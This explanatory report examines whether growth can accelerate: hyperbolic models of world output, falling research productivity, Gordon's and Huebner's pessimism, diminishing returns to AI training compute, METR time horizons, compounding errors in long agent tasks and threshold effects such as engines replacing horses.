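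That implied growth would speed up, which hasn't happened. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019 (Roodman, 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). The version with a 15-year doubling time for the industrial era comes closer, but it needs an extra era, with a 58-year doubling time, that Hanson found hard to interpret.

Hanson calculated that output would double every one to two weeks if the next speed-up resembled the earlier ones. The abstract of a later version gives the doubling time as "days, not years", and his four-exponential version gives anything from about 18 days to four years. All these estimates come from dividing today's doubling time by a few past ratios. The preferred version has only two such ratios from human history, to which he adds a third from the growth of animal brains. These figures show how large another similar jump would be, but they are very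 weak evidence that one is due.

### Roodman's random histories

A smooth curve leaves out shocks such as the Black Death and the fall of Rome, and critics can always call a deviation from it a break while supporters call it noise. David Roodman, working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to determine how much noise to expect. His model kept the tendency toward hyperbolic growth but added random shocks with lasting effects. Larger economies grow faster in the model, so one lucky century early on can change the whole later path.

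Roodman fitted this model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people at $400 each, and ends at $74 trillion. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Output had become infinite by 1527 in half of them, and in a few this happened thousands of years earlier.

Starting the simulations in 2019 instead gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the equation is right, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. The smooth version of his curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Reaching that level from 2019 would require the world economy to grow by about 11% a year, roughly three times as fast as it grew between 2000 and 2019.

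Roodman tested the model against history. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He then added the 1820 figure and simulated forward to 1870, and did the same for 1913. Both times, actual output was above the 90th percentile of the simulations. If the model were right, three such results in a row would be very unlikely. Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past.

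All four of his data points since 1990 fell below the model's predictions, and growth was steadier than the model implies. The hyperbola therefore fits the broad trend over 12,000 years well, but it underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates it in the past few decades.

### How much is guesswork

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely on estimates of populations thousands of years before the first censuses. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) reports that Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to go back to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. Garfinkel found almost no evidence that the speed-up around the Industrial Revolution continued an older hyperbolic trend, and he thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

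The three analyses share sources, so they don't independently confirm one another. Hanson (2000) took his output series from the economist Brad De Long, who built it on the population estimates that Kremer used. The other main series, by Angus Maddison, draws heavily for its figures before 1500 on the same 1978 atlas that Kremer used, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

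By Kremer's figures, the world's population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600, so the growth rate roughly doubled long before industrialization. That increase depends on his estimate of 170 million people in the year 1. Other estimates for about that date, which Kremer prints in an appendix, range from 133 million to 300 million. With 300 million and everything else unchanged, the growth rate falls slightly, from 0.043% before the year 1 to 0.037% after it.

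Kremer's fit also depends on fewer data points than it seems to. The world had fewer than a billion people in 27 of his 37 periods, so those points cluster in one corner of his chart. The ten periods after 1850 largely determine the slope when every period counts equally. When he gave longer periods more weight, the slope was nearly the same, but population explained 62% of the variation in growth instead of 92%.

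Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors would tend to hide his result, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast. He also thought that even large errors in ancient populations couldn't change the finding that growth was extremely slow. He's right about that, but early growth is extremely slow in Hanson's eras too. Kremer and Hanson disagree about whether growth sped up within the farming era, and the data are too poor to tell.

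Garfinkel also argued that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when given more recent data for one of its key parameters, and that it probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before the modern era. He favoured an alternative in which growth in each era followed no clear pattern but stayed below some rough maximum.

Replying in the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 were too noisy to use, but thought that discarding them mostly left the question where it was before anyone looked at them. He argued that a model with three exponentials needs more assumptions than one in which growth speeds up continuously with some noise. He also argued that the three-exponential model is a terrible fit for the data after 1500, which Garfinkel trusts most.

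Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means an exponent e of 1, but that any e above 0 implies infinite output in finite time. He estimates e at about 0.55 for world output, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. He also objected that nobody had written the rival account as a statistical model, so there was no way to calculate how well it fits. But he was open to growth having sped up in episodes, and he put "significant weight" on those episodes all being in the past.

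### Growth since 1500

Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doubling times of world output since the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years and the second about 600, ending in 1570. The next six took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. This looks much more like continuous acceleration than a switch from one constant rate to another.

But a single transition can produce the same pattern if it spreads slowly. Christiano himself suggested that sudden-looking changes in world growth may come from a small, fast-growing part of the world gradually becoming a large one. Suppose that 99% of an economy grows by 0.1% a year and the remaining 1% grows by 3.5%. Total growth starts at 0.13% and rises to 0.9% after a century and 3.2% after two, as the fast part takes over. Over those two centuries, total output is hard to tell from a hyperbola. Growth then levels off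 just below 3.5%.

That makes the most recent decades the most informative ones. After 1975 the doubling time in Christiano's list lengthened to 20 years and then to more than 20. If the doublings had kept shrinking as Roodman's exponent implies, the next three would have taken about ten, seven and five years, and output would have become infinite around 2007. The lack of any acceleration for half a century is the strongest evidence against extending the hyperbola. (Christiano counts it against continuous acceleration too, though he notes that it also fits badly with Hanson's model.)

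The record therefore supports a large rise in the growth rate between about 1700 and 1970, and no rise since. Before 1500, growth may have accelerated slowly, held at a constant rate or consisted of a series of local booms and collapses.

### How the loop broke, and what could close it

Kremer's theory explains both the acceleration and its end. Technology can improve faster and faster, but there's a limit to how fast people can have children. While technology improved slowly, population growth kept up and held income near subsistence. Once technology improved faster than population could respond, income per person began to rise. At low incomes, more money means more surviving children. At high incomes, it means fewer children, partly because parents' time is worth more and schooling lasts longer. Kremer concludes that population growth slows because people get richer, not because of famine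 or environmental collapse.

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, though IBTimes UK puts the peak at 2.3% in 1963. The United Nations expects the population itself to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

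After the demographic transition, more people still produce more ideas, and more ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer increases the population. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, a stable population then gives exponential growth at a constant rate. If ideas also get harder to find, maintaining that rate requires a growing number of researchers.

Roodman uses a small example to show how reinvestment can make growth accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, reinvestment is four times as large, so it adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output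 rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

Explosive growth requires that rising output can buy more of every important input. An input that grows only at its own pace can hold back the rest. Since the demographic transition, that input has been people. A rich society can build factories and laboratories as fast as it can pay for them, but it can't increase its supply of scientists in the same way.

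Machines that could do the work of people would remove this limit. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* argues that falling fertility should restrain growth unless machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. In that case, more output would pay for more machines, the machines would produce more ideas, and the ideas would raise output again. The machines would have to replace people in nearly all the work that matters, including research, because any essential task that still needed a person would become the new limit. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, though he expects delays in adopting inventions to keep it finite.

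Closing the loop wouldn't guarantee lasting growth, since production also uses up resources that nobody can manufacture. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy depletes faster than sunlight renews them, his simulated economy grew rapidly, ran down those resources and collapsed.

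## Measures that stay flat or fall while technology advances

If a technology keeps improving exponentially only because more and more people research it, progress per researcher falls. People who expect technology to level off often cite charts of measures like this one, but whether the charts support their view depends on which measure is flat or falling.

### What a flat line can mean

People call progress flat when its growth rate is constant, when an index gains the same number of points every year, or when each unit of effort yields the same as before or less. All three can be true of one technology, as when it doubles every ten years, an index adds 10 points for each doubling, and the number of researchers also doubles every ten years.

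| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology level | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Growth rate, % a year | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Index | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Index gain, points a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Growth rate per 1,000 researchers, % | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

After 30 years, the technology is eight times better, the growth rate and the index gain haven't changed, and output per researcher has fallen by seven-eighths. The constant index gain reflects exponential growth only because this index is logarithmic.

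### Research productivity

The best-known evidence that output per researcher is falling comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries don't count as more research.

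The density of transistors on computer chips grew at a nearly constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling about every two years. Over the same period, the number of researchers needed to achieve this rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its starting level, halving roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues based the count of researchers on the research spending of more than 35 companies. For conglomerates such as IBM, they included spending only in proportion to the share of the company's patents that were in semiconductors.

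The wage series may understate how fast the wage of a researcher of constant ability has risen, because more people go to college than in the past and the average graduate may be less able. If so, the method overstates the growth in researchers. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) repeats the calculations with output per person in place of the graduate wage, and the table gives its results. For the crops, the first figure counts only research on the plants themselves, and the figure in brackets adds research on protecting them from pests and disease.

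| Area | Period | Change in research productivity, % a year | Time to halve, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.4 | 16 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.6 | 12 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.4 | 28 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.7 (−5.0) | 8 (14) |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2 (−3.2) | 11 (21) |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −5.0 (−2.1) | 14 (32) |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.2 (+2.4) | 32 (doubles in 28) |
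| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.4 | 29 |
| Sales of individual firms | Three decades | −10.3 | 7 |

The yields of all four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so this is another case of steady progress that took growing effort. Research productivity rose for cotton on the broader count, so Bloom and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they write that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere they look.

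For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. Approvals showed little trend for decades while research effort rose ninefold. By 2007 research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11, but approvals then picked up, and by 2014 the overall fall was a factor of five. Because this count treats minor and major drugs alike, the paper relies more on specific diseases, comparing improvements in survival from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific papers on each.

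Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) lists several reasons for caution. Official statistics may miss some of the gains, the cases may not be typical, chips are running into physical limits, and new ideas can take a long time to spread. The choice of cases could itself bias the results. Ayres's *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987) argued that research is most productive just after a breakthrough opens a new area, and becomes less productive as researchers exhaust that area. If so, anyone who follows one technology for 40 years will probably see research productivity fall, even if researchers as a group keep moving to new areas.

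This objection applies less to the figure for the whole economy, which includes new industries as they appear. That figure measures output as the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital don't explain. But unmeasured gains also matter most for this figure. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews complementary evidence from other papers and finds the same general pattern of rising research effort per improvement.

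Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a different objection and questions whether constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Density rose about three-million-fold in those 43 years while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher now adds more than 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year. Percentages are the right unit for Bloom and colleagues' question of whether constant effort brings constant growth, but they don't show that researchers get less done.

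### Why steady growth needs growing effort

Economists describe the relationship between effort and progress with an ideas production function:

growth rate = c·S^a·A^(−b)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra effort helps. It's 1 if twice as many researchers produce twice the growth, and less than 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how much harder progress gets as technology improves. If b is 0, a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth forever.

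If b is positive, the growth rate stays constant only when S^a rises as fast as A^b. When effort grows at a rate n, S^a grows at a·n. When technology grows at a rate g, A^b grows at b·g. Setting the two equal gives

g = a·n/b

Growth settles at this rate. If technology advances faster than this, new ideas get harder to find more quickly than the number of researchers grows, so growth slows. If it advances more slowly, the reverse happens and growth speeds up.

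In chips, research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7% a year, while density grew by 35% a year. If a is 1, then b is 6.7/35, or 0.19, and each doubling of density requires 2^0.19 times as many researchers as the last, an increase of only 14%. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate b at 2.6 when they use output per person as the wage, so each doubling of productivity requires about six times as many researchers. Research productivity has therefore fallen quickly in chips mainly because density doubles so often, not because each doubling makes the next one much harder.

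(A steady trend reveals only the ratio of a to b. If a is 0.5, then b for chips is about 0.1, and every past figure looks the same.)

Now suppose that the number of chip researchers stops growing. The function becomes the general growth equation from the start of this report with e = −b, so growth slows but never stops. After t years the growth rate is

g/(1 + a·n·t)

which is half its old level after 15 years. After 20 years, chips would be about 80 times as dense as when the hiring stopped, compared with about 1,000 times if it had continued. That's a big slowdown, but there's no ceiling in it.

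Technology can keep advancing while research productivity falls, but only if research effort keeps growing. The forecast therefore depends on how long effort can grow. Firms and governments can raise the share of people who do research, but that share can't pass 100%, so in the long run the number of human researchers can't grow faster than the population. If population growth ends, progress that depends on adding researchers slows too.

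Advances in technology can also increase effort, as they increased population for most of history in Kremer's theory. If S rises in proportion to A^s, the growth rate is proportional to A^(a·s − b). If a·s is greater than b, growth is superexponential even though each idea is harder to find than the last. This is why the supply of effort matters so much to people who expect AI systems to do research.

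### Steady incomes and Gordon's peak

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year on average since around 1870, a rate that multiplies income about 20-fold in 150 years. The Great Depression and the Second World War temporarily pushed it far off that path. On a logarithmic chart the line is close to straight, and neither electricity nor the computer caused an obvious lasting change in its slope.

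If ideas get harder to find, growth would have slowed without new inventions and many more people working on them. The ideas production function predicts a constant growth rate when effort grows steadily, so a constant slope doesn't show that these inventions made no difference.

The American economist Robert Gordon thinks the growth rate has passed its peak. In a 2012 paper, which The Open University's *Technology, innovation and management* summarizes, he argued that the past 250 years of growth may turn out to be an exception in human history. Many of the great improvements can happen only once. After a country has built suburbs around its cities or installed central heating and air conditioning, these changes stop adding to growth.

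His best example is the speed of mass travel, which rose 160-fold in under a century, from about 5 km/h for a horse-drawn omnibus in 1860 to about 800 km/h for the Boeing 707 in 1958. Airliners have since become slightly slower to save fuel. Concorde flew at up to 2,140 km/h from 1976 to 2003, but only 20 were built, with about 100 seats each, so it never carried many people.

In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon dates the fastest growth of US total factor productivity to between 1920 and 1970, when it grew by a little under 2% a year. It has grown at well under half that pace since. Income growth can still be fairly steady, because income per person also depends on how many people work, how much education they have and how much equipment they use. For example, more women took paid jobs after 1970, which raised income per person without any new technology.

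Gordon's productivity figures are good evidence of a slowdown in the United States. His argument from one-off inventions is weaker. It explains why old inventions stop contributing to growth, but growth falls only if new inventions contribute less than the old ones did, and a list of old inventions isn't evidence that they do. How fast technology appears to progress also depends on the measure. Airliners stayed at the same speed while the price of computing fell more than a billionfold between 1958 and 2006, by Nordhaus's figures.

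### Huebner's count of innovations

The physicist Jonathan Huebner made a bolder claim than Gordon, that innovation peaked long ago. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. Innovations per head rose until the 19th century and then fell throughout the 20th. The bell-shaped curve he fitted to the data peaks in 1873 and by 2024 falls below three events a year per billion people, which was the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

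He concluded that the world had reached about 85% of the limit of technology by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. As a check, he calculated US patents per person, which peaked in 1916.

Critics first objected to the list. One critic, in Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), called it arbitrary and said it had no basis as a measure of innovation. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, and noted that some of these had grown exponentially and others hadn't. Huebner had already addressed part of this criticism. He thought the list gave too much weight to recent decades, because it included 37 separate events from space shuttle missions, and that the real decline was steeper.

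Dividing by world population is also open to question. Modis (2005) argued in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of that population. Huebner's patent series avoids this problem because it covers only one rich country, but its decline didn't last. Bailey (2005) reported in *Creative Accounting* that patents per head had halved by 1985 but were back at 75% of the 1915 rate by 1999.

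Even if you accept the list, it shows a fall in innovations per person, not in total innovations. Huebner's formula, multiplied by population, gives about 22 events a year in 1873, 41 around 1980 and 36 in 2000, so the total kept rising for about a century after the rate per person peaked. This looks much like Bloom and colleagues' results, with the whole population counted as the research effort. If the fall per person is real, it also counts against Kremer's assumption that each person always has the same chance of inventing something.

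Huebner's limit on technology comes from the shape of his curve. He defined the limit as the total number of events under a bell curve, past and future. That total is finite whatever the data, because a bell curve falls so quickly toward zero. A curve on which innovation keeps getting slowly harder could fit the same decline and have no limit. Huebner compared his curve only with an exponential rise in innovations per head, and rejecting that alternative doesn't establish that a limit exists.

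### Returns to AI training compute

AI developers face a similar problem, with computing power (compute) as the effort. They first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, and they measure its error as a number called the loss. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that the loss falls as a power of the compute used in training:

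loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05)

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out how small that exponent is. Halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much compute, and ten times the compute lowers it by only 11%. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, which by this formula lowers the loss by 19%. OpenAI's charts made the diminishing returns hard to see because both axes were logarithmic, which turned the losses into straight lines, and the horizontal axis covered a far wider range than the vertical one.

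A 2022 DeepMind paper, known as the Chinchilla paper, found a line that bends, so each gain takes even more compute than a power law predicts. Ord considers this even worse news. But text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce the loss to zero, and the paper's formula includes a floor for this reason. By that formula, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes roughly a hundred times the compute, which is still a large increase but much smaller than a millionfold.

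The loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the increase in training compute from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a factor of a million. By the 2020 formula, that is enough to halve the loss once. Yet GPT-1 struggled to stay coherent for a paragraph, while GPT-4 could pass professional exams.

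Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive even though progress per unit of compute has not. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together these raise "effective compute" 12-fold a year. If the loss depends on effective compute in the same way as on actual compute, it falls by about 12% a year. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each gain, but Ord thinks they haven't changed the exponent, so each gain still takes many times more compute than the last.

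Since 2024 developers have also used compute for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, and for inference scaling, in which it works longer on each question. Ord compared the gains from each in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On a mathematics contest for strong high school students, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute per question. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The o3 chart is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

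Increasing reinforcement learning (RL) was cheap at first because developers had used so little of it. If RL makes up 1% of the cost of training, using ten times as much raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as the rest of training, using ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought that leading companies were close to that point and might get another jump or two in reasoning before further RL became too expensive. He estimated that a gain the size of a step between GPT generations would take a million times more RL compute.

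That last estimate combines several rough rules, so it could be wrong by a large factor. The evidence on RL comes mostly from one company's models on one kind of test. But every chart he examined shows the same broad pattern, in which equal gains require ever larger multiples of compute.

Poor returns on a test don't necessarily mean poor returns in practice. *The Scaling Paradox* allows that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than the usual measures of quality. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem on which a $100 query would make no progress. The extra compute could then be well worth its price, though the writer is unsure how common such cases are.

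As with chips, the forecast depends on whether effort can keep growing. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a commenter cited a post in which OpenAI said its compute and revenue had both tripled each year. Ord doubted that tripling compute had caused revenue to triple. He thought it more likely that rising revenue had let the company buy more compute, and he didn't expect the trend to last in the long run.

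In February 2026, Ord guessed that the boost AI gets from scaling up compute would fall by about half. He expected slight slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027, so the main part of his forecast has yet to be tested. He also said a new way of using compute might take over when the current ones run out, as new methods did in chipmaking.

The estimates he cites give a rough idea of how much a slowdown in spending would matter. Gains depend on the logarithm of effective compute. If training compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, and algorithms improved as before, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of 12-fold, and the yearly gains would shrink by 28%. If training compute stopped growing, they would shrink by 56%. The real effect would probably be larger, because researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms.

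## How steady improvement can have accelerating effects

Language models have improved far more in practice than their slowly falling loss suggests. Impact can grow faster than the underlying measure for several reasons, which don't all produce the same curve.

### When the index is a logarithm

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a gain of five ECI points goes with about one doubling of the time horizon. If the index rises by 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year and becomes eight times as long. A horizon that starts at one hour is 8 hours after a year, 64 after two and 512 after three, or about three months of full-time work. The index gains 15 points every year, while the horizon gains 7 hours, then 56, then 448. This growth is exponential, and under this rule it would be superexponential only if the index gained more points each year.

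The work behind this rule is by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), whose *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a capability score C, which the ECI puts on a different scale. The researchers took the models that METR had also tested, used about 60% of them to fit a straight line from C to the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the rest to check it. The line was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

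and it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median of 62%. GPT-4 has a C of 1.60, which gives 3.8 minutes, and GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives three hours. (METR's estimate for GPT-4 is 4 minutes.) By this formula the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of C, or about 4.5 ECI points.

Similar statistical models help explain why the two measures fit together. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats METR's method as a form of item-response theory, the statistics behind many exams, with human time as the scale of difficulty. The ECI uses the same kind of model without the human times. If benchmark difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time people need, the index will behave like the logarithm of the horizon. *BRIDGE* (2026) relies on a similar link to predict how long people would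 take on tasks that nobody has timed.

The rule also roughly held when progress sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's original doubling time of seven months, which mostly reflects older models, implies 4.7 points per doubling at the slower pace. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts the newer doubling time at about 3.5 months, which implies 4.4 points per doubling at the faster pace.

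A statistical consultant tried the same conversion on Anthropic's internal index in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The fit was almost perfect, but any two measures that rise with each generation of models will correlate, so the consultant's forecasts are more informative. The consultant predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before METR had published one, and METR's figure was about 4 hours, a difference of less than half a doubling. Nobody could properly check the forecast of 40 hours for the 50% horizon, because METR's longest task took people 30 hours.

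So the rule is a decent guide within the range of METR's tasks, but extending it beyond that range is a guess. It also doesn't cover messier work. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), estimates that horizons derived from the index are more than 30 times the task lengths seen inside OpenAI and Google. Even on clean tasks, a horizon eight times as long needn't mean eight times the ability. A student might solve one problem in an hour and need a week for another that is only somewhat harder, so part of the exponential growth in horizons may come from how people slow down on difficult work.

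### Small errors over long tasks

An AI agent working through a long task can go wrong at any step. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task, then its chance of completing n steps is p^n. Setting that to one half gives

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 90% of the time |
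|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Accuracy rises by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09 from row to row, while the task gets about ten times as long each time. When errors are rare, the task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

A chart of accuracy and a chart of task length can therefore give opposite impressions of the same progress. If the error rate halves every year, accuracy follows an asymptotic curve toward 100% and appears to have hit a plateau, while task length grows exponentially. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. By their formula, going from tasks of one step to tasks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps requires accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. (If accuracy instead rose in a straight line until it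 reached 100%, task length would grow hyperbolically and become infinite on that date.)

"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested how well models carry out long tasks, using an exercise that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. If its accuracy had been a constant 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

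To find out why accuracy fell as the task went on, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the task itself reduced accuracy somewhat. The more errors the models saw in their own earlier answers, the more likely they were to make new ones, and this was true of larger models too. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Models trained to reason before answering didn't show it.

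Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models answering without reasoning managed six at most. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. An advantage of less than a fifth of a percentage point per step would then be enough for GPT-5 to do 18 times as many additions as Gemini. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, though, and the researchers consider success on their exercise necessary but not sufficient for long practical tasks.

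*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same reasoning to METR's data, counting minutes of human time instead of steps. Its model assumes that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute stays the same throughout a task. Each agent then has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

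The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for more reliable results. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and about a quarter of that, 15 minutes, at 80%. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise, and found that his curve fitted about as well as METR's with one fewer parameter. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the model's factor of three is consistently too low.

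Both calculations assume that every error is fatal, but agents can notice and repair mistakes. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found newer models markedly better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it. Suppose an agent goes wrong at 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error. These errors still compound, but the task length the agent completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Forecasts of task length based on raw step accuracy will therefore underestimate agents that check their work. A modest improvement in checking can also greatly increase the task length an agent can handle.

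In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At 12 hours they still succeeded more than 20% of the time, well above what a constant failure rate would imply. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but he also points out that mixing people of different skill would produce the same pattern.

Tasks can differ in the same way. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao replies that METR's curves can't show this. If an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half the tasks and ten hours on the others, its overall success rate drops quickly and then slowly, as it would if its failure rate fell during each task, even though that rate is constant within every task.

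Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. If an agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others of the same length, the tasks themselves must differ. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao's own analysis found no clear evidence, for any model, of a failure rate that falls during a task. It found some evidence against a falling rate for five leading models in METR's older data, but that evidence depends on assumptions that can't be tested with those data.

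Whatever the cause, the way success falls with task length matters for work that requires high reliability. One analysis that Zhao cites models the probability of success as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where t is task length and s sets the scale. A κ of 1 is Ord's constant failure rate, and the best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.7, the 99% horizon is about 420 times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with about 70 times shorter at a κ of 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of a week of full-time work would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about six minutes.

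### Engines, chess programs and thresholds

A technology that has to replace something else may have almost no effect until it becomes the better option. Suppose an engine does a horse's work at four times the cost, and the cost of using a horse relative to an engine rises by 20% every decade. The costs are equal after 76 years. Some jobs suit engines better than others, so suppose the first owners switch when the engine still costs 20% more than the horse, and the last switch when the horse costs 20% more than the engine. Then no horses are replaced for the first 66 years, and all of them are replaced over the next 20.

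The changeover from horses to engines is quick because the jobs are similar. It would have taken 76 years if the first owners had switched when the engine cost twice as much as the horse, and the last when the horse cost twice as much as the engine. Steady improvement has sudden effects only where many users have nearly the same threshold for switching.

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, popularized the comparison with AI in his essay *Horses* (2025). In his account, steam engines appeared in 1700 and improved by 20% a decade for 200 years, which compounds to a 38-fold improvement. Horses "didn't notice" for the first 120 years, and then 90% of those in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. These dates are inconsistent, because the 120 years would end in 1820, but Jones also says 25 million American horses were still unaffected in 1920. The figures are round numbers from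 a five-minute talk, so they illustrate a threshold but aren't good evidence of how suddenly engines replaced horses.

The figures in Jones's chess example are inconsistent. He writes that computers improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years from 1985, and that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later. In the Elo system, a 90% expected score means a lead of 382 points, so going from 382 points ahead to 382 behind would take about 15 years at 50 points a year, not ten. A gain of 500 points in ten years would at most take the grandmaster's expected score from about 81% to 19%.

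The date is also doubtful, at least for the best machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and ArtsJournal's *Chess* describes an "unexpected equilibrium" between top players and computers after that match.

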